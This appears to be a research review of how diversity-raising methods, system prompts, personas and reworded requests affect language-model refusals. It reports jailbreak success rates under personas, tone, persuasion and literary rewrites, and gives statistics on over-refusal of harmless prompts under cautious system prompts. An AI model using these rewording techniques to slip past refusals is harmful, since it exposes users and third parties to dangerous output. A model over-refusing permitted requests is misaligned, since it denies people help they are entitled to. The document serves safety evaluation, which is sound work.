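Raters' taste can't explain all the lost diversity, because about 70% of what Tulu 3 lost had gone by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before preference optimisation began. Some of that loss may occur because supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards only the sample answer, even when other answers are good. *PRISM* (2026), which trains models to produce varied answers on demand, also attributes the loss of diversity to training data and learned weights, not just decoding.

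Using a base model instead of its tuned version gives more varied answers but worse ones. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts. Llama-3-8B gave an average of 8.13 different answers and its tuned version 2.58, counting answers with the same meaning as one. But the base model scored 1.28 for answer quality and the tuned model 7.62, as rated by another model.

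### What the chat template contributes

Some of the narrowing depends on the chat template, the set of markers around the user's message. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small tuned models the same instructions with the full template and as bare text. They used nine tasks, including answering everyday questions, finishing stories and recommending books. At a temperature of 1.0, the bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama-3-8B completed short stories from one set, removing the template doubled the average distance between its answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, which requested 1,024 random news items, the bare instruction produced items about sport, health and politics, while the templated one produced almost only science items.

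They then replaced the template's markers with meaningless ones, which increased variety only a little. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant increased it more, but still gave much less variety than the bare instruction. The models seem to have learned to give a narrow range of answers to anything laid out as a dialogue, whatever the markers.

Diversity rose with temperature under both formats, but by much less with the template. Adding a request for creativity to the templated prompt had mixed results. In a small Llama model, it raised story diversity from 0.33 to 0.34, while the bare instruction reached 0.48. It made travel recommendations more varied than the bare instruction did, but book recommendations less varied than the template alone did.

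Dropping the template has a drawback. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B with the standard template and tested it with and without that template. They fine-tuned another copy on instructions that had no template.

| Training and use | Diversity of stories | School mathematics problems solved | Score for following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.42 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
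| Template in training, bare instruction in use | 0.55 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Bare instruction in both | 0.53 | 43.6% | 31.4% |

The model did badly when the format in use differed from the one in training. The last row suggests that a model can give varied answers without losing these abilities, but only developers who do their own fine-tuning can use that method.

None of these tasks tests refusals. The bare instruction removes template markers, including those at which refusal seems to be determined in some models, so a deployer who drops the template to get livelier stories may also lose refusals. Until someone measures this effect, it is safer to keep the template and change the wording inside it.

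### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, which works with any model and needs no access to its probabilities.

1. The prompt asks for several answers at once, each with its probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities".
2. The model writes all five in one reply, with a number beside each.
3. If the application needs only one answer, it draws one of the five, either at random or in proportion to the stated numbers.
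4. For more variety, the prompt adds a threshold and asks only for answers whose probability is below it. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.001, and diversity generally rose as the threshold fell.

The model writes these numbers as text, and the software does not use them for sampling. The threshold is therefore an instruction that the model may follow loosely. The numbers still carry some information. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states with probabilities, its figures roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for a list that gave all states equal probabilities.

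Zhang and colleagues propose that each kind of request has its own most typical response. If the prompt asks for one joke, that response is the most familiar joke, but if it asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a set that resembles the range of jokes in the base model's training text.

Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct prompting in poems, stories and jokes. On the fully tuned Tulu 3 model, its diversity score was about 30%, roughly two-thirds of the base model's. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Raising the number of answers requested per reply from 1 to 20 increased variety but slightly reduced quality.

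It is less clear how much asking for probabilities adds to simply asking for several answers. In a small human study, people rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with a plain list of five and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling, so almost all the gain came from the list. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so most of their gain came from adding the probabilities.

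*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports an independent test of Verbalized Sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers scored 92.8% for coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 89.3%. This doesn't contradict the creative-writing results, since listing facts differs from writing poems, but it is a reason for deployers to try a plain request for a list first.

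Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Verbalized Sampling still helps when the temperature changes. They compared it with direct prompting and a plain list on the poem task, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. On both models, Verbalized Sampling balanced diversity and quality better than the other two methods, and raising the temperature could add further variety. This suggests that a deployer worried about refusals can use the prompt to get variety at a moderate temperature and avoid the high settings, where models refuse less often.

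### What the safety test covered

Zhang and colleagues claim that these gains come "without sacrificing" safety, and the abstract of the 2026 ICML conference version repeats the claim. Their evidence is one experiment, in which they gave 353 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT to six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the results with StrongREJECT's own judge. The table gives the average refusal rate for each prompting method.

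| Method | Refusal rate | Change from direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 98.22% ± 1.22 | |
| Reasoning step by step, then one answer | 98.58% ± 0.84 | +0.36 |
| Plain list of answers | 97.20% ± 1.41 | −1.02 |
| One answer per turn over several turns | 98.60% ± 0.62 | +0.38 |
| Verbalized Sampling, standard | 97.45% ± 1.29 | −0.77 |
| Verbalized Sampling after step-by-step reasoning | 97.81% ± 1.81 | −0.41 |
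| Verbalized Sampling over several turns | 97.91% ± 0.88 | −0.31 |

With the standard version, about nine prompts per model were not refused, instead of about six. Every difference in the table is smaller than the margin beside it. But all four methods that ask for several answers in one reply scored below direct prompting, while the other two scored above it. That could be chance, or a list format could weaken refusals very slightly.

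Refusals did not fall far from 98% when the prompt asked for several answers with probabilities, which is good evidence that this request is not itself a jailbreak. When asked about starting a forest fire, one model wrote several different refusals, some blunt and some with a warning about the law.

The claim in the abstract is broader than that. StrongREJECT consists of plain harmful requests, and Golchin and Wetter found that recent models rarely answer these harmfully. Zhang and colleagues mention no jailbreak prompts in their description of the test. A prompting method could have no effect on firm refusals and still get a model to answer requests that it only just refuses, but this test would contain few such requests.

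They also don't report how many tries each prompt got, or whether the judge scored every candidate answer separately. Both matter more for this method than for direct prompting because one reply may contain five answers. If the judge read the reply as a whole, four refusals and one harmful answer might have counted as a refusal. If it scored each answer, 2.55% of answers were not refusals, and the share of five-answer replies with at least one non-refusal could be anywhere from 2.55%, if those replies contained no refusals, to 12.75%, if each contained only one non-refusal. The any-of-$N$ formula can't narrow that range because it assumes independent draws, and the model writes each answer after seeing the ones before it.

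The table has no row for a lowered threshold either. This is the most important gap, because a refusal is a highly probable answer to a harmful request in a tuned model, and a low threshold instructs the model to avoid probable answers. Zhang and colleagues' theory also gives reason for concern, since they designed the method to recover the range of the base model, which has had no safety tuning. The standard version kept its refusals, which suggests that refusing is more robust than a preference for familiar jokes, but the setting that gives the most variety has no published refusal rate.

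Developers who use the method should therefore have a judge read every candidate, including those the application doesn't draw, and test the exact threshold they plan to use. They should also test harmless prompts, since Zhang and colleagues measured refusals only on harmful ones.

### Letting a base model write some of the words

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several other ways to raise diversity without retraining, including prompts that make the model start from a random string, prompts in several languages, and truncation methods such as min-p. Prompting in several languages needs particular care because Zhou and colleagues found that unsafe compliance rose when they translated part of a harmful request.

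Wang and colleagues instead have a base model and its tuned version generate one answer together. They call the method BACo, for base-aligned collaboration ("aligned" here means tuned).

1. The tuned model always writes the first token.
2. At the end of each word, a simple rule called a router chooses which model continues. In the best-performing version, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting. Otherwise the base model continues if its own top token has a probability below a threshold, and the tuned model continues if not.
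3. The answer ends only when the tuned model's most probable next token is the end marker.

The second step assumes that a base model's predictions are uncertain where many continuations are reasonable, so those are good places to take words from it. With a higher threshold, more of the words come from the base model and the output is more varied.

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly with Llama-3-8B and Olmo2-7B on open-ended instructions, dialogue and stories. They report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest competing methods that need no retraining. Four human judges found its answers more creative than those of the tuned model alone for 79.6% of the prompts in one set and 61.8% in another. Switching between the models at random also increased variety, but mostly in wording rather than meaning. The method needs access to both models and took 22.9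 seconds and 29.2 GiB of memory per answer, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 GiB for the tuned model alone.

Wang and colleagues did not test refusals in their main evaluation, which covered open-ended tasks, mathematics, instruction following and multi-turn conversation. They acknowledge in their impact statement that greater diversity "might amplify harmful generations if safeguards are not in place" and recommend content filtering.

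The method may weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues showed that safety tuning makes the largest difference in the first few tokens of an answer, and Wang and colleagues found that the base model contributes most near the start. The rule about the first token gives limited protection. If the tuned model writes "I" on its way to "I cannot help with that", the router may take the next word from the base model, which has no particular tendency to continue with a refusal. But if the tuned model gets as far as "I cannot", the base model will probably finish the refusal, as the untuned Llama-2 usually did in Qi and colleagues' test. Which happens more often depends on the threshold, and a deployer could find out by running the method on direct harmful requests at several thresholds.

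### Sameness as a safety problem

All of these methods treat diversity as a possible risk to safety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that the loss of diversity is itself a safety problem and should be central to the field.

Rios-Sialer argues that training data underrepresent or misrepresent minority groups, that generative models amplify whatever is most common in those data, and that tuning narrows the output further. Rios-Sialer wants models to remain able to produce rare outputs because unusual cases teach us things that typical ones don't, rare events often have large effects, and many rare perspectives are rare because society has pushed them aside. The harm falls first on the people whose perspectives disappear, but Rios-Sialer expects it to spread. If millions of people get the same few stories and ideas from the same models, they may gradually lose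 the ability to imagine alternatives, and with it some of their influence over their own culture.

On this view, safety tuning also homogenizes models, since it deliberately pulls their behaviour towards what developers consider safe. Rios-Sialer accepts that purpose but argues that the tuning narrows much else by accident, and that researchers have barely studied how to make models safe without making them uniform.

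The paper's experiment is about gender bias, not refusals. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common, but in some stories that began with "nurse and his partner", the model still made the nurse a woman. The experiment clearly shows the model returning to a default, but it can't show whether restoring variety would weaken refusals or whether uniform refusals do any harm.

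The argument also doesn't require varied behaviour everywhere. Someone could accept it and still want a model to refuse a dangerous request every time while telling many different stories about nurses. This is difficult in practice because one training process shapes both behaviours, and the methods above affect all of a model's output unless a deployer restricts them to certain requests. Rios-Sialer also claims that advanced prompting techniques don't make output more creative. Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against that for poems and stories, although their method recovered only two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

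Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that systems which generate several candidate answers and pick the best become more likely to return unsafe output when the candidates are too alike.

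## Writing the system prompt: cautious against creative instructions

A system prompt that tells a model to put safety first makes it refuse more harmful requests, and usually more harmless ones too. The effect of a creative system prompt is less clear. The nearest evidence comes from work on personas, where an imaginative persona made jailbreaks succeed more often on some models and less often on others.

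A limited search found no experiments that ran both a cautious and a creative system prompt on the same models using SALAD-Bench or in-the-wild jailbreak prompts. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some experiments compare a cautious instruction with no instruction or with an instruction to answer directly. Others give the model a personality or a job without mentioning safety.

### Telling a model to refuse or to answer

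Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, came closest to a direct comparison. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority. "Answer" prompts tell the model to answer directly when it can, and "refuse" prompts tell it to turn down requests that may enable harm. Other families ask it to clarify unclear requests, rely on evidence or offer safe alternatives. Each family has three versions at each of three levels of detail, which range from vague phrases such as "prioritize safety" to explicit conditions with a default for doubtful cases.

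The open models' refusals were measured on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and all 450 prompts in XSTest. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30 XSTest prompts each, so one changed response could move their refusal rates by several percentage points.

A higher refusal rate on harmful requests can mean that a model tells harmful from harmless better, or only that it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of safe ones, then

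$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means refusals separate unsafe from safe requests more cleanly. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The average $c$ fell from 0.553 under answer prompts to 0.302 under refuse prompts, and it fell for all 13 models. Differences in $d'$ were small and varied between models. One of the few significant differences was between answer prompts, which averaged a $d'$ of 2.46, and evidence prompts, which averaged 2.25. At a $d'$ of 2.46, lowering $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 3.7% to 6.3%.

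More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily without reliably improving $d'$. A deployer who replaces "prioritize safety" with a page of conditions can expect more refusals, but not necessarily better-chosen ones. The model mattered more than the prompt. After setting aside the other factors, model identity explained 91% of the variation in $d'$ and prompt family explained 8%. For $c$, the figures were 94% and 29%.

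One weakness of the judging is that the first judge, Llama-3.1-8B, is a small model that was given only the answer, not the request. Another is that the analysis counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. The answer prompts aren't creative prompts, although a deployer who wants a lively assistant might well include similar instructions.

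Cui and colleagues tested one cautious prompt on four models from 2024: GPT-3.5, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B. The prompt for at least GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B was the original Llama 2 system prompt, which made Llama 2 itself refuse many more harmless questions. They report that GPT-3.5 rejected "around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more benign ones", and that Mistral Large rejected about 20% more toxic prompts and 10% more benign ones.

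Cui and colleagues don't say whether these increases are in percentage points, but they almost certainly are. GPT-3.5 refused 12.7% of the harmless prompts without the system prompt, so a relative rise of 55% would take it only to about 20%, yet Cui and colleagues describe the shifts for all four models as large. The table therefore adds the increases, as percentage points, to the published rates without a system prompt.

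| Model | Toxic prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% → about 97% | 13% → about 68% |
| Mistral Large | 73% → about 93% | 10% → about 20% |

Applying Gupta and Tanwisuth's formulas to these rates gives GPT-3.5 a $d'$ of about 1.4 both with and without the system prompt. The prompt made the model far more likely to refuse but no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Mistral Large, $d'$ rose from about 1.9 to 2.3, so the same kind of instruction improved this ability somewhat. These estimates are rough because the rises are rounded. The harmless prompts come from the deliberately difficult OR-Bench Hard-1K, so the increase in refusals of everyday harmless requests would be smaller.

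*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) tested system prompts ranging from helpfulness first to extreme caution. The safety-focused prompts made over-refusal worse, though even those did not make the models refuse every harmless prompt. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a system prompt designed to produce psychologically informed refusals cut average compliance with SORRY-Bench's reworded harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0%, while fine-tuning cut it to 0.0%.

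### Short, principled and rule-based caution

An informal student experiment for a university course, which was not peer reviewed, tested whether the style of a cautious system prompt matters. The three styles were a few sentences asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a list of eight principles, and about thirty lines of rules. The student tested each style, and no system prompt, on two 8-billion-parameter models derived from DeepSeek-R1. One had little safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1-8B, had been trained specifically to avoid harmful answers. Each run used 150 ordinary OR-Bench prompts, 50 hard harmless ones, 200 toxic ones and 100 general knowledge questions. The student repeated each run three times with new samples.

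Every system prompt greatly increased the less trained model's refusals of toxic prompts. With a suitable prompt, its refusal rate on toxic prompts came within 5% of RealSafe's, while it refused about half as many of the hard harmless prompts and a tenth to a fifth as many of the ordinary ones. RealSafe was easy to beat on over-refusal, since it refused 98% to 100% of the hard harmless prompts.

The shortest prompt caused the most over-refusal in the less trained model. The student suggests that a vague instruction makes a model more cautious. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that clearer prompts increased refusals, and it did not hold for GPT-4o in a follow-up test. There, the principles produced the least over-refusal on hard prompts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rules produced the least for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

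None of the three styles was creative, and the differences between them are probably too unstable to guide a choice. Results varied widely between runs, and the student ran no significance tests. The two main models were also built on different base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so safety training may not explain all of the gap between them.

### Imaginative and cautious personas

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven open models system prompts with personas based on five personality traits from psychology, with no mention of harmful requests. Two of the personas roughly match the contrast between creative and cautious instructions. The "openness" persona has "a vivid imagination and a passion for the arts", and the "conscientiousness" persona is organised, dutiful and careful to consider consequences.

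When 50 AdvBench requests were asked plainly, the ASR was 0% for every model under every persona. However, AdvBench requests are so easy to refuse that this test might miss a small weakening of refusals.

The personas mattered once the researchers added jailbreaks. They used three published attacks. One needs to see only the model's replies, another its token probabilities, and the third all of its parameters. They prepared each jailbreak prompt against the model without a persona and reused it unchanged, so only the system prompt varied. They generated all answers with greedy decoding. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. GPT-4's labels matched the majority view of three people on 92 of 100 test answers.

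The table gives the ASR for the attack that uses token probabilities.

| Model | No persona | Imaginative persona | Cautious persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 98% | 94% |

The cautious persona produced the largest change in the experiment, taking Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. Deployers therefore shouldn't count on a system prompt that describes a careful character to work as a safety instruction.

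Across all 21 combinations of model and attack, the imaginative persona had the higher ASR in 12, the cautious persona in 3, and they tied in 6. The imaginative persona's ASR was only 1.5 percentage points higher on average, but would be 3.8 points higher without Llama-2-7B's result in the table. Many of the individual gaps are one or two requests out of 50, and the 21 results share models and requests. These results are weak evidence that imaginative personas make jailbreaks slightly easier on average, and good evidence that the effect on a particular model can go either way.

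The effect also depended on the requests. With all 520 AdvBench requests, the cautious persona again raised Llama-2-7B's ASR, from 1.5% to 53.9%. On MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the same attack on the same model scored 0% under every persona. The researchers judged those two sets with a keyword list that had wrongly flagged 53.2% of harmless answers in their own check. Because the list flags too much, it is unlikely to have missed many successes, so the zeros are probably real.

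Park and colleagues propose measuring this sensitivity as one minus twice the standard deviation of the ASR across the six conditions (the five personas and no persona), so a higher score means the ASR varies less. Llama-3-8B scored 0.881 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.621, although their ASRs without a persona were similar (88% and 90%). The score needs to be reported with the ASR, since Vicuna-7B scored 0.977, close to the maximum, because the attack worked at least 94% of the time whatever the persona.

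### Everyday roles

Deployers assign a model a job more often than a personality, so Park and colleagues randomly sampled 15 role prompts from a filtered public collection of user-shared prompts. They tested these on the two Llama-2 models under the attack that uses token probabilities. The table shows six of the 15 roles.

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B ASR | Llama-2-13B ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
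| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Role-playing game master | 66% | 44% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

The creative writing coach had the highest ASR of the 15 roles on the smaller model and the second highest on the larger one. But every role raised the smaller model's ASR, and the data analyst raised it to 74%, so creativity can't be the main cause of the increase on that model.

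The larger model's results fit the idea of a creative effect better. Eight technical roles averaged 13.5%, about the same as no system prompt, while the writing coach, the game master and a wildlife narrator averaged 40%. However, this grouping was made after the results were known and includes only three creative prompts. Park and colleagues conclude that differences in role or wording do not readily explain the results. Still, the gap justifies testing a storytelling system prompt against jailbreaks before release, even if the prompt never mentions safety.

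An informal experiment, also without peer review, tested whether an expert role changes compliance with plain harmful requests. Its author put one of nine short phrases before each of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests and ran six models 16 times at a temperature of 0.7, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The phrases went into the user's message, so the results are only weak evidence about system prompts. Asking for an answer in the voice of a PhD-level expert raised compliance by 40.5% for two Qwen models and 18.5% for two Llama models, but lowered it by 30% for two gpt-oss models.

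Those changes are relative, so a 40.5% rise would take a compliance rate of 20% to about 28%. The expert phrase was the only one of the nine that reliably raised compliance across the models as a group. For the gpt-oss models, all nine phrases lowered compliance by between 28% and 41%, including one that only told the model to take a deep breath. Because such different phrases produced similar drops, the results suggest that the score without a phrase was unusually high, or that any added sentence had much the same effect. The other phrases, which used emotional pressure or urgency, have more to do with the tone of the user's request than with the model's role.

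### Changing the persona and the temperature together

Park and colleagues also varied the temperature, but only for Llama-2-7B. Under the attack that uses token probabilities, the ASR differed most between personas at a temperature of zero, and the differences shrank as the temperature rose. Without a persona, the ASR rose from 2% at zero to 20% at 1.0. Under the attack with access to all parameters, the ASR was 16% to 18% for every persona at zero, and the differences grew at higher temperatures. The attack that uses only the model's replies had an ASR of 0% to 18% across temperatures, with no clear trend, and differences that small are weak evidence with only 50 requests.

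One mechanism could produce both of the clear patterns. Greedy decoding can turn a small difference in probability into the difference between always refusing and always complying. Suppose a single early token decides whether the model complies, and the probability of complying is 45% with one persona and 55% with another. With greedy decoding, the first persona always refuses and the second always complies, a gap of 100 percentage points. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 preserves the original probabilities, so the gap is only 10 points. When both probabilities are below 50%, both personas always refuse under greedy decoding, which hides the gap, as can happen in SALAD-Bench's scores.

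The researchers did not test this explanation, and for the second pattern they suggest instead that random sampling weakens the attack text's influence on the answer. Under either explanation, testing with greedy decoding can exaggerate or hide the difference between two system prompts. A deployer who plans to run a creative persona at temperature 1.0 should compare it with the cautious one at that temperature.

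### Threshold, role or form

A system prompt could change refusals in at least three ways: by moving the threshold at which the model refuses, by changing the role it plays, or by changing the length and form of its answers. Existing data support a shift in threshold when the prompt mentions refusing, but leave the other two mostly unresolved.

If only the threshold moves, refusals of harmful and harmless requests should rise or fall together while $d'$ stays the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results mostly fit that pattern, as does GPT-3.5 in Cui and colleagues' test. Mistral Large does not quite fit, because its $d'$ improved. *Please refuse to answer me!* applies the threshold idea directly. During decoding, it adds or subtracts the next-token probabilities that a model produces under an extremely cautious system prompt, to make refusal more or less likely.

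The evidence for a role effect comes from Park and colleagues' personas, which contain no instruction about refusing. To test whether a persona's meaning or its exact wording mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts, kept ten paraphrases for each personality trait, and ran them on Llama-2-13B under the attack that uses token probabilities. The traits kept the same order as with the original prompts. The imaginative persona was the most vulnerable, with an average ASR of 46.8%, while the cautious one averaged 20.0%. Trait explained about 74% of the variation between paraphrases, which shows that meaning mattered.

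Wording also affected ASR. For every trait, the paraphrased prompts had a higher average ASR than the original, by 6 to 17 points. The original cautious prompt had an ASR of 14%, the same as no persona, and its paraphrases averaged 6 points higher. A test that compares one cautious prompt with one creative prompt could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of style.

A role may also work by shifting the model's threshold for refusing. The researchers trained a linear classifier on Llama-2-13B's internal states just before it began to answer, and it separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with an AUROC of at least 0.971. Personas with a higher ASR also scored higher on average along the direction the classifier had learned. Any accurate classifier would partly show this pattern, since a persona with more successes has more high-scoring cases. As a stronger check, the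 researchers applied the classifier to the everyday role prompts, which it had not seen. The AUROC there was 0.890, and a role's average score correlated with its ASR at 0.61. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the direction causes the refusals.

Park and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so we cannot calculate $d'$ for their personas. An imaginative persona might make the model more willing to answer any request, which would change its threshold, or less able to recognise harmful requests, which would lower $d'$. Gupta and Tanwisuth included harmless requests but no creative personas. Testing creative personas on both harmful and harmless requests could distinguish these possibilities.

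The third explanation, length and form, has not been tested directly. A creative system prompt might produce longer and more detailed answers, and GPT-4 counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was complete. A persona could therefore raise the ASR by making the model more thorough after it had already agreed to answer. That does not explain the jump for Llama-2-7B, which refused far less often under the cautious persona. In a separate comparison scored by keyword list, which does not measure completeness, the persona raised that model's ASR from 2% to 56%, close to the 58% from GPT-4 scoring. Length remains a possible cause of the smaller changes on other models.

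A deployer could test whether answer length explains the increase in harmful answers by adding a neutral system prompt that asks for long, detailed answers but gives the model no character. If that prompt increases harmful answers as much as the creative one does, length is probably responsible. If only the creative prompt increases them, the role matters.

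## Testing the wording of requests: tone, literary form and formatting

People can ask for the same harmful thing in very different ways. Researchers have tried to measure how much this matters by rewording harmful requests while keeping the intent. The attack success rate (ASR) changed by anywhere from almost nothing for ordinary rephrasing to more than 50 percentage points for elaborate literary rewrites. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers counted successes and how much they changed besides the wording.

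### Ordinary rewordings

SORRY-Bench rewords each of its 440 requests in 20 ways, which Xie and colleagues call linguistic mutations: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings or ciphers, and five languages other than English. They gave the reworded requests to eight models from 2024 or earlier and compared the results with those for the original requests, which are all instructions. The averages below come from the published changes for each model.

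| Rewording | Average change in harmful requests fulfilled (points) | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of instruction | −4 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Role play | +11 | −4 to +30 |
| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| Persuasion techniques | +27 to +45, depending on the technique | 0 to +67 |

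Six of the eight models refused slightly more often when the request was phrased as a question. For three of them the difference was one percentage point, or about four requests, well within the variation between runs. The other three, Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, fulfilled between 35% and 68% of the original requests, so the finding mostly applies to models with weak refusals. Technical vocabulary was the only writing style that made every model more compliant.

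Persuasion had much larger effects, but it changes more than the wording. It gives the model new information, true or false, by adding a claim about who is asking or why the request is legitimate.

The results for ciphers and languages depend partly on whether a model can understand the request, so a low fulfilment rate may only mean that it could not. Most models replied to enciphered requests with nonsense, which SORRY-Bench counts as refusal, so their fulfilment rates dropped by 15 to 68 points. GPT-4o could read two of the four ciphers well enough that its rates on them rose by 12 and 16 points. Translation into Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi raised the rates of GPT-3.5, Llama-3 and Gemma by 20 to 60 points but lowered those of Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, which struggle with these languages.

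### Emotional tone and eleven chances

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested tone on its own. They took 512 harmful prompts from HarmBench, the multilingual set MultiJail and the "Do Anything Now" collection, and rewrote each in 11 styles, including polite, fearful, flattering and threatening. They did this once with fixed templates and once by having GPT-4.1 write a natural version. They ran the prompts on 16 models at temperature zero and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses.

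The largest reported rise in ASR was 57 points, for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 7.0% to 64.5% on HarmBench. Across all 48 combinations of model and prompt set, the median rise was about 20 points for GPT-4.1's rewrites and about 10 for the templates. The smallest rise for the rewrites was 0.6 points, for Grok 4 on the "Do Anything Now" prompts.

Even 20 points probably overstates the effect of a change of tone on a single message. On HarmBench, the 16 models had an average success rate of 10.4% on the original prompts and 36.1% on GPT-4.1's rewrites. But in Panda and Rai's breakdown by style, no style exceeds 13.8% on HarmBench, and the eleven styles average 7.4%. These figures fit together best if the per-model rates count a prompt as a success whenever any of its eleven versions worked. In that case, each restyled prompt had eleven tries and the original had one, which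 would raise the success rate even if tone had no effect on the average answer.

On HarmBench, curious, fearful and compassionate versions of the requests drew harmful answers 12% to 14% of the time, slightly more often than the original wording. Scolding, threatening and passive-aggressive versions stayed below 3%, well below the original. A gentle or worried tone therefore seems to weaken refusals slightly, while hostility seems to strengthen them. On the "Do Anything Now" prompts, every style drew harmful answers less than 13% of the time, compared with an average of 32.1% for the original prompts. If the two sets of figures share a denominator, rewriting a jailbreak prompt that already works usually stops it from working.

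The any-of-eleven rate is reasonable for a user who keeps trying new tones until one works, though the fair baseline is then the original prompt sampled eleven times. The single-style rate is the right one for a frightened person who writes once.

### Formatting phrases already in the test sets

The wording of standard test prompts is itself a style. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the first four words set the format and the last two carry the subject, and many harmful test prompts have the same structure. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, define ASR inflation as the increase in ASR that such style patterns cause while the harmful intent stays the same:

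$$\text{inflation} = \text{ASR}(\text{style pattern} + \text{intent}) - \text{ASR}(\text{intent alone})$$

The researchers had GPT-4o cut each prompt from seven test sets down to its core intent, using only words already in the prompt. A second model checked that the meaning was preserved, and the researchers checked 100 examples by hand. This left 2,134 pairs of full prompts and bare intents, which they ran on 36 models. For 32 of the 36, the full prompt had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the bare intent ($p = 0.0002$ in a paired test). All seven sets showed the effect, and in SORRY-Bench and a medical set it appeared in 34 models. Mistral models had the largest increase in ASR, while Gemma and Llama models had little increase or a decrease.

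The count shows that the effect is widespread but does not measure its size, and the removed words may matter. A bare phrase such as "healthy snacks" does not ask for anything. A model can reply with a short definition or ask what the user wants, and a judge would mark either reply as harmless. Part of the inflation may therefore come from requesting a task rather than only naming a topic. Xiao and colleagues found the same effect with other judges and with style patterns they added themselves, so GPT-4o's editing is unlikely to have caused it. Still, any instruction to produce something invites a fuller answer than a topic does.

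Attention weights show how much a model draws on each part of the prompt. For each open model, the study subtracted average attention to the intent from average attention to the style pattern. Models with a larger difference tended to have more inflation, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.456, but this link was absent on XSTest and the medical set. Neither model size nor release date predicted inflation.

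### Literary and scholarly rewrites

The largest effects come from the most elaborate rewriting. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite harmful prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test, in five literary or scholarly forms, such as theological debate and stream-of-consciousness memoir. They tested the results on 31 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original prompts had an ASR of 3.84%. The rewritten prompts had an ASR of 55.14% (the benchmark's headline figure is 55.75%), ranging from 36.83% for the least effective form to 64.68% for the most effective.

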